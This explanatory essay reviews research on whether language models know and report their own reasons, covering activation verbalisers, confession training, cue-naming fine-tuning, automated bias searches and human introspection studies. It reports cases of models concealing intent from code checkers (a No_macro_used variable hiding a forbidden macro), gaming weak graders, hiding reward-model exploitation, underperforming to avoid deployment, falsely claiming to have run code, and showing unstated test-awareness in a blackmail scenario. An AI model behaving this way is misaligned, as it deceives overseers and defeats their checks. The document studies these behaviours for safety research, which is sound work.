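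The method uses three copies of a model. The first, the target, stays unchanged and supplies the activations, which are lists of numbers. The second, the verbaliser, receives one activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of it. The third, the reconstructor, receives only the description and produces an estimate of the activation. Training reduces the average squared distance between the estimate and the original. The reconstructor learns by adjusting its output towards the original activation. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error.

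The researchers report quality as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstructions) / (average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

A reconstructor that gave the average activation every time would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Theirs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective doesn't require readable English, so the two copies could have developed a private code. To avoid this, the researchers first trained both on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. They later found that paraphrasing the descriptions, or translating them into French, made the reconstructions only slightly worse.

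The researchers then applied the method to Claude Opus 4.6 during safety tests. In one test, the model learns that an engineer named Kyle plans to shut it down and is having an affair, and they check whether it blackmails him. In one run it declined, and its reasoning never mentioned that the situation might be a test. But a description of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

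To measure how common this was, the researchers took 50 random points from each response and counted the response as test-aware if the description at any point indicated that the model was aware of a test. By this measure, the model was test-aware in more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those, it never wrote that it might be in a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports rates of 26% on a well-known set of coding problems, 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding, and under 1% in ordinary conversations.

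The descriptions are right about general topics roughly 64% of the time but about specific details only 24% of the time, according to The Decoder's news article *AI safety tests have a new problem*. Those figures cover claims about the text the model was reading, which researchers can check. Because claims about what the model suspects can't be checked that way, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether their measure moved in the right direction. When they made the test prompts more realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven evaluations they tried. When they altered the activations to make the model more or less inclined to think it was in a test, the measure rose or fell to match.

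This is good evidence that the model had suspicions it didn't write down. The percentages mean less, because the 50-point rule is arbitrary. On the blackmail test, the method even detected suspicion less often than the model stated it.

### Noticing a cue and knowing that it mattered

A juror can notice that a defendant is well dressed without realizing that this affected her verdict. Similarly, the model in the Rome example must represent the user's guess somewhere, because it has read it. Finding the guess in its activations wouldn't show that the model also represents the guess's influence on its answer. The model can be concealing a reason only if it represents that influence.

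An experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shows how a cue that a model represents can be an actual reason for its answer, but it doesn't settle whether the model doesn't know that reason or doesn't say it. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, after a line of code in its instructions implied that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without the line, it always gave an odd number. Descriptions of the model's activations mentioned the reward, so the researchers edited them to say "penalty" instead. They used the reconstructor to turn both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often.

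The represented reward was therefore an actual reason for the even numbers. But the model could have responded to it without representing that it was doing so, much as the juror responded to the suit. The behaviour also changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it on the public version of the model.

A case involving another model, Claude Mythos Preview, comes closer. Its task instructions prohibited macros, but it used one anyway and added a variable to its code called No_macro_used, set to True. Although its written output contained no reasoning about a grader, The Decoder quotes a description of its activations that called the variable a "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics". If the description is accurate, the model represented the purpose of its action while acting and left that purpose out of the text, which would be concealment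 in the full sense. But this is only one case, and the verbaliser could have invented a claim as specific as one about purpose.

A milder case shows why such readings need care. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions referred to deception only at the point where the model wrote its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive anyone. A separate analysis of the model's processing indicated that it had worked out the sum before using the tool and gave its own result more weight. The model seems to have known that the numbers differed, but the evidence doesn't show that it knew why it chose 491.

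Models can conceal their reasons. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit known flaws in the systems that score models' responses, and to hide that it was doing so. Anthropic reports that AI auditors identified this motive in 12% to 15% of attempts when they could read descriptions of the model's activations, compared with under 3% when they used other tools. Some of the descriptions labelled the model's odd habits as responses to these flaws, so the auditors could have found the reason there, but they usually missed it.

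### What happens when researchers simply ask

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) tested whether the model Qwen3.6-27B would report its own misbehaviour, including gaming a coding test, lying under pressure and shifting an ethical judgement towards the user's view. The researchers scored its answers by AUROC, which is the probability that the model leans further towards "yes, I did" on a transcript in which it misbehaved than on one in which it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1.

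Follow-up questions to the model scored 0.776 on average, so its answers contained information about what it had done. But the score depends on the probability the model assigns to "yes", so a model can score well without admitting anything. A model that gave "yes" a 20% chance when it had done what it was asked about, and 5% when it hadn't, would score well while still denying everything. In one example, the model kept claiming that it had run some code when it hadn't.

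Training the model to be honest in general raised the score to 0.864. General examples of honesty contain little about what influences this model, so the gain suggests that it already knew of some influences it hadn't reported. Training it on questions about its own behaviour scored slightly higher, at 0.877, and giving those questions to a separate "observer" role within the same model raised the score to 0.907. The observer's advantage over existing methods was largest for deference to the user and for numerical estimates that the model's own values had shifted. Such influences leave few traces in a transcript, and general honesty training didn't fully recover them.

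The scores don't cleanly separate concealment, which might explain the first gain, from ignorance, which might explain the second. A more capable outside model that only read the transcripts scored 0.828, so a careful reader could have inferred much of what Qwen reported, and Qwen may have inferred it the same way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a follow-up question lets a model put together clues that it hadn't put together when it answered. An admission reached that way wouldn't show that the model was hiding anything earlier.

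### Rewarding confessions

In December 2025, OpenAI researchers introduced a more direct test of whether models admit what they know when they are rewarded for it. They trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to answer a request and then write a confession. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tests „Confessions“ to uncover hidden AI misbehavior*, the model uses the confession to list the instructions its answer should have followed, including unstated ones, and to assess whether it followed them. A separate reward depends only on the confession's honesty, so a model that cheats in its answer can keep any reward it got for cheating and earn another by admitting it.

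Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why they expect this to work even with a judge that models can fool. Suppose a coding problem is so hard that an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the grader. The trick then earns more reward on average. In the confession, a lie might also fool the judge half the time, but admitting the trick is easy, and so is verifying the admission. If the judge accepts honest admissions more than half the time, admitting the trick earns more reward on average than lying about it.

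One experiment supports them. The researchers asked a model for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words, and graded it with a judge that was bad at counting. The model learned to fool the judge by writing "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length. During training, the judge got worse at spotting bad answers, but the accuracy of the model's confessions rose to nearly 100%, although the same weak judge was grading them. The Decoder reports that across the original stress tests, the model broke a rule and then hid it in only 4.4% of cases.

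These high rates of admission suggest that the model knew about much of its misconduct. Its failures to admit violations also fit the ignorance hypothesis, since Barak and colleagues found that the model was more likely to miss a violation when it had been confused than when it had broken the rule on purpose.

But a confession mainly reports what a model did rather than why. In one test, models had an incentive to give wrong answers because the prompt said that a model scoring above 50% would not be deployed. After confession training, the model sometimes admitted submitting wrong answers without saying that it was trying to stay below the threshold. And when the researchers tested whether a monitor could detect the influence of a hint or a bias, the monitor often did worse with confessions than with the chain of thought. The researchers didn't find this surprising, because confessions are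 meant to report wrongdoing and being influenced by a hint isn't necessarily wrong. But it means the 4.4% figure gives little reassurance about cases like the user's guess.

Another result fits the prediction that honesty training carries over to new subjects. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions and found that the models also became more willing to admit hidden objectives. This training wouldn't teach a model what its objectives were, so it presumably had that knowledge already.

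### Training a model to name its cues

Verbalisation fine-tuning, which Turpin and colleagues proposed in 2025, applies more directly to cues like the user's guess. They gave Llama 3.1 8B multiple-choice questions with and without cues that pointed to a wrong answer. When a cue changed the answer but the reasoning left this out, Claude 4 Sonnet lightly edited the reasoning from the run without the cue so that it mentioned the cue and ended on the cued answer. When the cue made no difference, they kept the original reasoning. They then trained Llama on these examples, using only two kinds of cue: a black square beside the suggested option, and a wrong first answer that the researchers had forced the model to give.

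The researchers then tried to make things worse by using reinforcement learning to reward the model for choosing the cued wrong answer, with seven kinds of cue. They compared this model with two controls. One had only the reinforcement learning. The other was first trained to reason as though the cue weren't there, which is Turpin's preferred way of making reasoning consistent. The table gives averages for the five kinds of cue not used in the first stage.

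| First stage of training | Cue named before reinforcement learning | Cue named after it | Answers that silently followed the cue after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 11% | 88% |
| Ignoring cues | 4% | 1% | 99% |
| Naming cues | 43% | 94% | 6% |

The first two columns of figures count only answers that the cue influenced, and the last counts all answers. By the end of reinforcement learning, every model followed the cues almost every time, and only the one that had learned to name them usually said so. Before reinforcement learning, the consistency method did better, with 2.5% of answers following a cue without saying so, compared with 6% for verbalisation. The consistency method therefore works well as long as nothing rewards the model for using the cue.

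The rise from 8% to 43% on unfamiliar cues seems to come from the model reporting what it already knew, since brief training on two cues carried over to five others. The model was also selective at first. When an unfamiliar cue hadn't changed its answer, it avoided blaming the cue 97% of the time. The researchers averaged this figure with the rate at which the model named cues that did matter, so a model that always or never named the cue would score 50%. The model scored 68% before reinforcement learning and peaked at 77% during it, then fell to 57% as it began naming the cue almost every time. By then the cue nearly always did decide the answer, so blaming it every time was rarely wrong.

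The training may also have changed the model's actual reasons. The edited examples name the cue and then argue towards the answer it suggests, so a model that learns from them may start to reach its answers that way. The cue would then affect the answer through the written reasoning, which in Turpin's terms moves it from B to A. The explanation would be faithful even though the model never discovered a hidden influence. That is a good result if the aim is to catch models using cues, but it is weaker evidence of what Llama knew before the training. Turpin and colleagues also note that the unfamiliar cues were fairly similar to the ones they trained on, and that the method might fail with a cue the model would find very unlikely or hard to describe.

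### Admissions that nobody can check

Honesty training can only bring out what a model already knows about itself. If the model doesn't know that the user's guess influenced its answer, it has nothing to disclose, and what it learns from the training instead depends on the grader.

Suppose a grader can't check what swayed the model, and accepts 90% of confessions but only 60% of denials because confessions sound candid. A model that can't tell whether the guess influenced it gets the most reward by always confessing. So does a model that can tell, because the grader accepts false confessions more often than honest denials. Training on this reward would teach both models to give the same reports.

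OpenAI's judge also works without an answer key. Barak and colleagues see this as an advantage because it lets them train confessions on every kind of task, not only on special honesty tests. They checked for false confessions and found that training changed little when the model had behaved well. Most of the time, the model correctly reported good behaviour or didn't raise the subject. But the check covered specific kinds of misconduct that a judge could define in advance, and a subtle influence on an answer is harder to rule out.

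Models can make false confessions. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) gives an example from a control model, in which the researchers had implanted no hidden quirk. When asked about its goals, the model confessed to specific, sinister-sounding ones about maximising engagement and data, but the details came largely from the question. A grader looking for candour might have rewarded this confession.

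*Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* warns that confessions may lose their value if developers use them to train bad behaviour away. If a model is penalised for what it confesses, it can avoid the penalty either by behaving well or by misbehaving and not confessing.

Graders can stop rewarding false confessions by rerunning the question without the cue, but a model that can't tell when a cue swayed it would still learn only how often such cues matter. If users' guesses changed its answer in 70% of the graded examples, it would score best by always saying that the guess had swayed it, and it would be wrong in the other 30%.

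## What can a model learn about its own reasons from the outside?

If a model always attributes its answer to the user's guess, and that explanation is right in 70% of cases, the model knows something about itself that anyone who had read the graded examples would also know. This kind of self-knowledge is like knowledge of somebody else, and a model could get it in several ways. Its training text includes published research on language models, so it may have learned that models tend to agree with users. It can read its own transcripts, and researchers can tell it the results of their tests on it. Fine-tuning, the further training that developers use to shape a model's behaviour, may also enable it to describe tendencies that nobody described to it.

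Some of this evidence is much more specific to the model than the rest. A model can only learn from papers published before it was trained, and these mostly describe older models. Models also differ a lot, as the cue tests showed, so a model's explanation could be badly wrong if it were based on what is typical of other models. Transcripts describe the right model, but a transcript of the Rome conversation can't show what the user's guess changed, whereas the results of a counterfactual test can.

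### People explain themselves much as observers would

Psychologists have long argued about whether people have a better way of knowing their own reasons than an outsider does. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) proposed that people usually explain a judgement by asking themselves what would plausibly cause such a judgement, using theories that most people in their culture share, rather than by consulting a memory of how they made it. If that's right, an outsider who holds the same theories should give the same explanation.

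Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by asking women to read a long application from a woman who wanted to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. They varied whether the applicant was physically attractive, had superb academic credentials, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated her on four qualities and then said how these five factors had influenced each rating. A separate group of observers, who never saw the file, answered general questions, such as how much someone's attractiveness would affect their liking for her.

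The researchers compared the ratings from different versions to work out how much each detail actually mattered. The table gives correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship.

| Rating | Readers' accounts and observers' guesses | Readers' accounts and actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.84 | 0.14 |
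| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The readers knew what had affected their ratings of intelligence, but so did the observers, whose guesses correlated at 0.98 with the actual effects. It is common knowledge that good grades make a person seem intelligent. On the other three ratings, the readers' accounts were nearly worthless, and the observers were wrong in much the same way. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that an accurate report is evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's. By the same standard, a model's accurate self-report shows privileged access, meaning an advantage over an outsider with the same evidence and resources, only if the outsider would have done worse.

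They also predicted which influences people would miss. People should be good at identifying the real cause when it is noticeable and plausible and has few plausible rivals, and bad at identifying influences like order and position. In another of their studies, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position, and when asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. The models that Turpin tested in 2023 also failed to mention the position of the sample answers.

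The human evidence has limits. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, and that their studies don't show people could never observe their own thinking. Each correlation in the table also rests on only five details and on group averages. Those averages would hide an individual reader who knew that the spilled coffee had put her off.

Critics replied in 1978 that the theory was unfalsifiable and defined causes incorrectly. It does seem suspicious to explain wrong reports by a lack of access and right ones by a theory that happened to fit. But the experiment with Bellows could have produced evidence against Nisbett and Wilson, because the readers might have been more accurate than the observers. The complaint about causes is harder to dismiss. Each reader saw only one version of the file, so she couldn't observe what she would have thought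 of the applicant without the coffee. The experiment tested her knowledge of a difference between groups, which isn't quite the same as knowledge of her own reasons.

If people don't observe their reasons directly, they need some other source for what they say about themselves. The psychologist Daryl Bem suggested one in the 1960s with his self-perception theory, which holds that people partly infer their attitudes from their behaviour and its circumstances. Someone who notices that she keeps walking to work, although she has paid for a bus pass, may conclude that she likes walking. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment in which Bem and a colleague had people write essays against their own opinions. Those who believed they had chosen freely to do so moved towards the view they had defended. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion, apparently without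 noticing any change. Still, self-perception can be informative, and the review *Self-Knowledge* discusses it as a way people might come to know themselves better.

In *How we know our own minds*, the philosopher Peter Carruthers (2009) argues more generally that people learn their own beliefs, desires and other attitudes by applying to themselves the ability they use to interpret others. He compares this with three other accounts of how understanding other people's minds relates to knowing one's own, all of which allow people to introspect their attitudes.

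Even on this view, a person has more to interpret than an onlooker does, such as her inner speech and memories. Nisbett and Wilson accept this too. They imagine a man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. He may have reached this answer by asking why people enjoy parties and then checking that his six worst enemies weren't present. An observer could ask the same question but couldn't make that check.

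A language model has less of this private evidence than a person does. Its chain of thought is its closest equivalent to inner speech, and researchers can usually read that too. Any advantage it has over a well-informed outsider would therefore have to come mostly from its activations or parameters. That advantage seems small so far, since Mayne and colleagues found that other models' explanations helped their predictors almost as much as the model's own did. Nisbett and Bellows found something similar in people.

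### Tendencies that come with fine-tuning

However, a fine-tuned model can apparently describe a tendency that it has neither read about nor seen in its own outputs. Jan Betley and colleagues reported this in 2025. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues describe the experiment and repeat it on a smaller model in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025). The training examples show only choices, such as taking a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller, certain one. None of them describes the model or labels the choices as risky. Yet when researchers later ask the model how it approaches such decisions, it describes itself as risk-seeking.

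Bozoukov and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B in this way and asked it, for example, whether it preferred risk or safety, or where it would put itself on a scale from 0 (completely risk-averse) to 100 (completely risk-seeking). They classed all of its responses as self-aware. They also questioned a model they had trained to write insecure code, and it described its code as insecure in 85% of responses.

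They then looked for the smallest change that would produce these descriptions. Training one very small addition to a single layer of the model was enough. They could also skip fine-tuning and add a single steering vector, a fixed list of numbers, to the model's activations. The model again called itself risk-seeking every time. A vector from the insecure-code training produced risk-seeking answers only about 10% of the time, so the wording of the questions doesn't explain the result.

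It's unclear whether the model inspects its tendency or has stored it in a form that also affects its output. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) takes the first view, arguing that Betley's result requires privileged access to the model's internals. It also argues that the success of steering vectors suggests an introspective mechanism, because the model had to detect a change inside itself.

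But the steering vector also suggests a simpler explanation. If one fixed push towards risk makes the model choose the gamble, the same push could make it answer "risk" when asked what it prefers, without the model examining anything. The description would be grounded, because it has the same internal cause as the behaviour, but it wouldn't have to come from self-observation. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) defines introspection as gaining knowledge that training data neither contains nor implies. Thousands of risky choices in the training data seem to imply "I take risks", so Betley's result probably doesn't qualify under that definition. Settling the matter would take tests that separate inference from inspection.

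Stored knowledge would do just as well for stating reasons accurately. How far that knowledge extends matters more, and the results there are less encouraging. The vectors for risk and for insecure code were almost unrelated, which led Bozoukov and colleagues to suggest that models may adopt separate "self-aware personas" for different contexts. A model that can describe its attitude to lotteries may be unable to describe how much it defers to users. Risk-taking is also a familiar trait with a familiar name, unlike the Greek-letter rule that models followed but couldn't state.

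A tendency also doesn't explain every choice that fits it. Suppose the risk-seeking model chooses a 50% chance of $1,000 over a certain $10. It might say that it chose the gamble because it likes risk, but a cautious model would have chosen it too.

### Searching for influences that nobody has named

A model that has neither read about an influence nor absorbed a description of it could still learn about it from tests, but it is hard to know what to test. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search for influences in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. They use "bias" for any feature that systematically shifts a model's decisions, whether or not the shift is unfair.

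To start the search, a language model reads 30 sample inputs, such as loan applications, and suggests features that might affect the tested model's decisions, without seeing any of those decisions. For each feature, a language model then edits the inputs to produce pairs, with the feature added or strengthened in one version and removed from the other. The tested model decides on both versions.

The researchers look at the pairs where the two decisions differ. In a hypothetical set of 2,500 pairs, the model might approve 150 applicants only with the feature and 90 only without it. Random variation should change decisions about equally often in each direction, so the surplus of 60 suggests a real influence, with a net effect of 2.4 percentage points. The researchers use a statistical test to check whether the surplus is larger than chance would explain, and they set a stricter threshold when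 there are more features to test. Finally, they discard any feature that the model cited as a factor in more than 30% of its responses to those pairs. The remaining features are influences that the model mostly leaves out of its stated reasons.

The search covered seven models and three tasks: hiring, lending and university admissions. In one pair of loan applications, a single sentence about religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. It treated the applicant's debts as too high for their income when it refused the loan, but wrote that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same debts when it approved the loan. Across 2,500 applications, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

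Researchers had already found some of the influences by hand. In hiring, for example, five of the seven models favoured women. Others were new. Gemma 3 27B approved more loans when the application had a formal tone (4.4 points) or suggested good English (4.8 points), and QwQ-32B preferred job candidates who spoke Spanish (4.0 points), although the job description didn't mention languages.

Arcuschin and colleagues also tested the method on biases they had planted. They instructed Gemma 3 27B to secretly favour or penalise certain features, and the search found 34 of the 40 biases, always with the right direction. The results for individual features are less certain, because about a third of the reported effects have 95% confidence intervals that include zero, and changing a name may also change what the rest of the application seems to imply.

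The researchers present this as a tool for auditors, but developers could also pass the findings on to the model, in its instructions or through further training. Claude could then tell a loan officer that an applicant's religion has a small effect on its decisions, even though it had not detected the effect on its own. This would provide the self-model that Turpin's second route requires, at least for the tasks that someone had tested.

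The search would leave gaps in that self-model, partly because it counts a factor as cited even when the model dismisses it, as Grok 4.1 Fast did when it called an applicant's background "irrelevant to financial underwriting". A model that wrongly denied an influence could therefore be counted as having disclosed it.

The search also tests only the plausible features that a language model suggests. Nisbett and Wilson's participants relied on plausibility too. The search is much better than they were at rejecting plausible causes that had no effect, because it runs an experiment on each one. But it can still miss a real cause that seems implausible, such as the position of a pair of stockings. Researchers can add their own suggestions, which helps if they think of a cause the model missed.

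### Why outside knowledge often stops at "probably"

Even a complete list of influences would describe only how the model behaves on average. Suppose researchers have asked it the Rome question thousands of times, including a user's guess of New York in a random selection of runs. It answers New York in 60% of runs with the guess and 25% without. Then a user guesses New York and the model gives the same answer. The model has all of these results and has to report truthfully whether the guess was the reason.

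Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, show how much such data can reveal. Their probability of necessity (PN) is the probability that an outcome would not have happened without a certain cause, given that both the cause and the outcome did happen. Here, it is the probability that the guess was an actual reason for the answer. If *h* is the rate of New York answers with the guess and *n* is the rate without it, then

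(*h* − *n*) / *h* ≤ PN ≤ min(*h*, 1 − *n*) / *h*

when *h* is at least as large as *n*. The lower limit is (0.60 − 0.25) / 0.60, or about 58%. The upper limit is 0.60 / 0.60, or 100%. So the guess was necessary for at least 58% of the New York answers that followed it, and possibly for all of them.

The gap exists because the two percentages don't show how individual runs would have changed. Each row of this table gives a possible breakdown of 100 runs by what each would have produced with the guess and without it. Both rows fit the data.

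| What the guess does | New York either way | New York only with the guess | New York only without the guess | Rome either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only ever attracts the model to New York | 25 | 35 | 0 | 40 |
| Attracts it in some runs and puts it off in others | 0 | 60 | 25 | 15 |

In both rows, 60 runs produce New York with the guess and 25 without it. If the guess never turns the model away from New York, 35 of the 60 answers depended on it, which fixes the probability at 58%. If it also turns the model away in 25 runs, all 60 answers depended on it. The first assumption may be wrong, because a user's guess might prompt the model to check the latitudes when it otherwise wouldn't have.

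The limits themselves need weaker assumptions. Whether the user offers a guess must be unrelated to anything else that affects the answer. Random assignment ensures this, but ordinary conversations don't, because users may offer guesses mostly on hard questions. The measured rates must be accurate and apply to the current version of the model and to this question. There must also be a fact about what each run would have produced without the guess. Because models pick their words partly at random, that comparison has to keep the random draws the same.

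The model can therefore truthfully say, "Your guess was probably the reason." Tian and Pearl note that courts have used a similar rule, holding a defendant responsible when exposure to something more than doubles the risk of harm. If exposure doubles the rate of harm, the probability that it caused a given case is at least 50%. The user's guess multiplies the rate here by 2.4.

Most of the influences that Arcuschin and colleagues found are far too small for this. Suppose Claude approves 50% of applicants from minority religions and 46.3% of otherwise identical applicants. (The difference is from the study, but the rates are invented.) The lower limit is then 0.037 / 0.50, or about 7%, and the upper limit is still 100%. Claude could say that religion has a slight effect on its decisions overall, but it would have no basis for telling a successful applicant whether religion was probably the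 reason.

Nisbett and Wilson had the same difficulty estimating how many people a cue had influenced. They had 81 students memorise pairs of words such as "ocean-moon", and later asked them to name a detergent, hoping for "Tide". Across eight such cues, the share of students giving the expected word rose from 10% without the cue to 20% with it. The difference suggests that the cues influenced 10 students in 100, but as in the table, that is only a minimum. When asked, about a third of the students said the words had probably affected them. For some words nobody claimed an influence, while for others the number who did was as high as 244% of the estimate, so the students' reports had little to do with how often the cues had influenced them.

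More detailed data can narrow the limits. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) describes Tian and Pearl's general limits as the tightest available without assumptions about how the causes work, so narrowing them requires extra knowledge. Kuroki's *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (2012) narrows them using other measurements of each case.

For example, suppose the figures of 60% and 25% come from many questions about pairs of cities, and the model knows the cities well in half of them. On those questions, it gives the wrong answer in 20% of runs when the user suggests it and never without the suggestion. On questions about unfamiliar cities, it gives the wrong answer every time the user suggests it and half the time without the suggestion. The averages are still 60% and 25%. But when the model gets a familiar pair wrong after a user's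 suggestion, the suggestion must have been necessary, because the model never makes that mistake without it. For an unfamiliar pair, the probability that the suggestion was necessary is exactly 50%.

Combining experiments with records of ordinary behaviour can help even more. Tian and Pearl give an invented example of a drug that half of all patients choose to take. In an experiment that assigns the drug at random, 16 in 1,000 patients die with it and 14 in 1,000 without it, so it looks nearly harmless. Outside the experiment, 2 in 1,000 of those who choose the drug die, compared with 28 in 1,000 of those who don't. Because those who avoid the drug are half of all patients, their deaths amount to 14 in 1,000 patients overall, which is as many as would die if nobody took it. So none of the people who choose the drug would have died without it, and the drug caused every death among them. Developers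 could look for similar patterns by comparing experiments with conversations in which users decide for themselves whether to offer a guess.

So outside evidence can occasionally justify "this time", when the limits for a certain kind of case reach 100%. The unfamiliar cities are probably more typical. Outside evidence can show that half of the model's mistakes there depended on the user's suggestion, but not whether a particular mistake did, unless someone reruns that case without the suggestion.

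## Can a model correct for an influence it cannot detect in itself?

A model that can only report that a user's guess was probably the reason for its answer might still try to answer as though it had never read the guess. Turpin suggested that this kind of correction might not require introspection.

In *Mental Contamination and Mental Correction*, Wilson and Brekke (1994) set out the conditions people must meet to correct an unwanted influence on a judgement. They have to suspect that the influence exists, want to correct it, know its direction and rough size, and have enough control over their judgement to adjust it. A teacher marking the essay of a pupil she likes may suspect that she is being generous and want to be fair, but she can't tell how many marks to take off unless she knows roughly how many her liking added.

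Wegener and Petty (1995), in *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment*, found that people who try to correct a judgement shift it in the opposite direction to the bias they think they have, so the result depends on their theory of the bias. If they overestimate the bias, they overcorrect, and if there was no bias, the correction creates one. For example, if a teacher's liking for a pupil adds two marks and she takes off five to compensate, the pupil gets three marks fewer than a stranger would for the same work.

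A model that relies on outside evidence has the same difficulty. If tests show that a user's opinion raises the model's support for that opinion by an average of two points, the model could subtract two points every time. But if a particular user's opinion had lowered its support by one point, the subtraction would leave its answer three points below the one it would have given without that opinion.

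### Asking models what they would have decided

It's hard to measure how well people correct for a bias, because nobody can make a juror forget a defendant's race and ask her again. With a model, researchers can simply leave the race out of the prompt. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) compares a model's answers when it tries to ignore a fact with its answers when the prompt omits that fact.

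The researchers took 65 yes-or-no decisions from an existing dataset, such as whether to approve a loan or award a scholarship, where "yes" is always good for the person. Combining each decision with two genders and four races gave 520 prompts. They also wrote a blinded version of each decision, which leaves out race and gender and refers to the person as "they". They rebuilt the prompts from templates because other details in the original dataset varied with race and gender. For example, it described some 60-year-old military recruits as "young" and others as "elderly".

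They tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, and GPT-4.1, a much more capable commercial one, though newer models have since overtaken both. Before a model picks its next word, it gives every candidate a score called a logit. The difference between two logits is the natural logarithm of the odds:

logit(yes) − logit(no) = ln[P(yes) / P(no)]

A difference of 0 means "yes" and "no" are equally likely, and each additional point multiplies the odds of "yes" by about 2.7. The table shows how far this difference was, on average, from its value for the blinded version of the same decision.

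| What the researchers told the model | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about bias | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Not to discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| To ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| To say what it would have decided without knowing them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| To consider only a redacted version, placed after the original | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every attempt at correction took the models further from the answers they gave when they didn't know the person's race and gender. By default, mentioning race and gender typically changed Qwen's odds of "yes" by a factor of about 4 and GPT-4.1's by about 47. When the researchers asked what the models would have decided without knowing, the factors were about 235 and 10,000. Even changes this large may have little effect on the answers, because a nearly certain model's odds can change a lot without changing its answer. For example, a drop in log-odds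 from 10 to 5 only lowers the probability of "yes" from 99.995% to 99.3%.

The biases between groups mostly shrank at the same time, which is possible because two answers can move closer together while both move further from the blinded answer. Suppose the blinded answer is 0, and by default the model gives a woman +1 and a man −1. If an instruction to ignore gender makes the model give both of them +5, the gap between them falls from 2 to 0, but each answer's distance from the blinded one rises from 1 to 5. The model then treats the two alike, but not as it would have without knowing their gender.

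Similarly, Qwen became more inclined to say "yes" under all three of the simpler instructions. Part of this shift may come from the extra wording, since the blinded prompts apparently didn't include it. Both models still favoured Black people under these three instructions. Only the redacted version removed any clear sign of group bias, but its answers were about two to three times as far from the blinded answers as the default answers were.

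Some corrections reversed the bias, as we would expect from Wegener and Petty's work. In a scholarship decision, GPT-4.1 favoured men by 0.67 logits. When the researchers asked what it would have decided without knowing whether the applicant was a man or a woman, it favoured women by 1.95 logits. In the same decision, Qwen went from favouring women by 0.22 logits to favouring men by 1.19 after the researchers told it not to discriminate.

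The instructions gave the models reason to suspect a bias and correct for it, but no information about its direction or size. Turpin reported in *Unfaithful Explanations in Chain-of-Thought Prompting* that asking models to be unbiased seemed to reduce the effect of social stereotypes, but he doubted that this would help with biases nobody knew to mention. Christian and Mazor's results suggest that such requests are unreliable even for biases the prompt names, at least if the aim is to recover the answer the model would have given without the biasing information.

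People aren't good at this either. Christian and Mazor cite research showing that people who know how something turned out misjudge what they would have predicted beforehand, even when they are told to overcome this hindsight bias.

### Calling a blinded copy

Unlike a juror, a model can send the question to a fresh copy of itself, leave out the facts that might bias the answer, and read the copy's answer. Christian and Mazor gave both models a tool for doing this. The model then doesn't have to estimate the direction or size of its bias, because it can test how it would answer without those facts.

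But the models have to use the tool, and they mostly didn't. When told to ignore race and gender, Qwen called a copy of itself in 30% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 24%. When asked what they would have decided without knowing race or gender, Qwen did so in 8% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 35%. They made almost no calls when told not to discriminate or when given no instruction about bias.

Some calls also revealed the person's gender to the copy. GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender, but it left in gendered pronouns, as in "she has excellent grades", in 33% of calls when told to ignore this information and 18% when asked to imagine not having it. Qwen did so in 78% and 65% of calls, and it sometimes stated the gender outright. In other calls the model left out the question, as if the copy could see the rest of the conversation.

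To test what the models would do with a properly blinded answer, the researchers wrote the redacted prompts themselves and gave the models the copy's reply. Both models usually followed it. Their final answers were closer to the blinded ones than their default answers were, and showed no significant bias for or against any group. So models can make good use of a blinded answer, but the calls these two made themselves suggest that they couldn't reliably get one.

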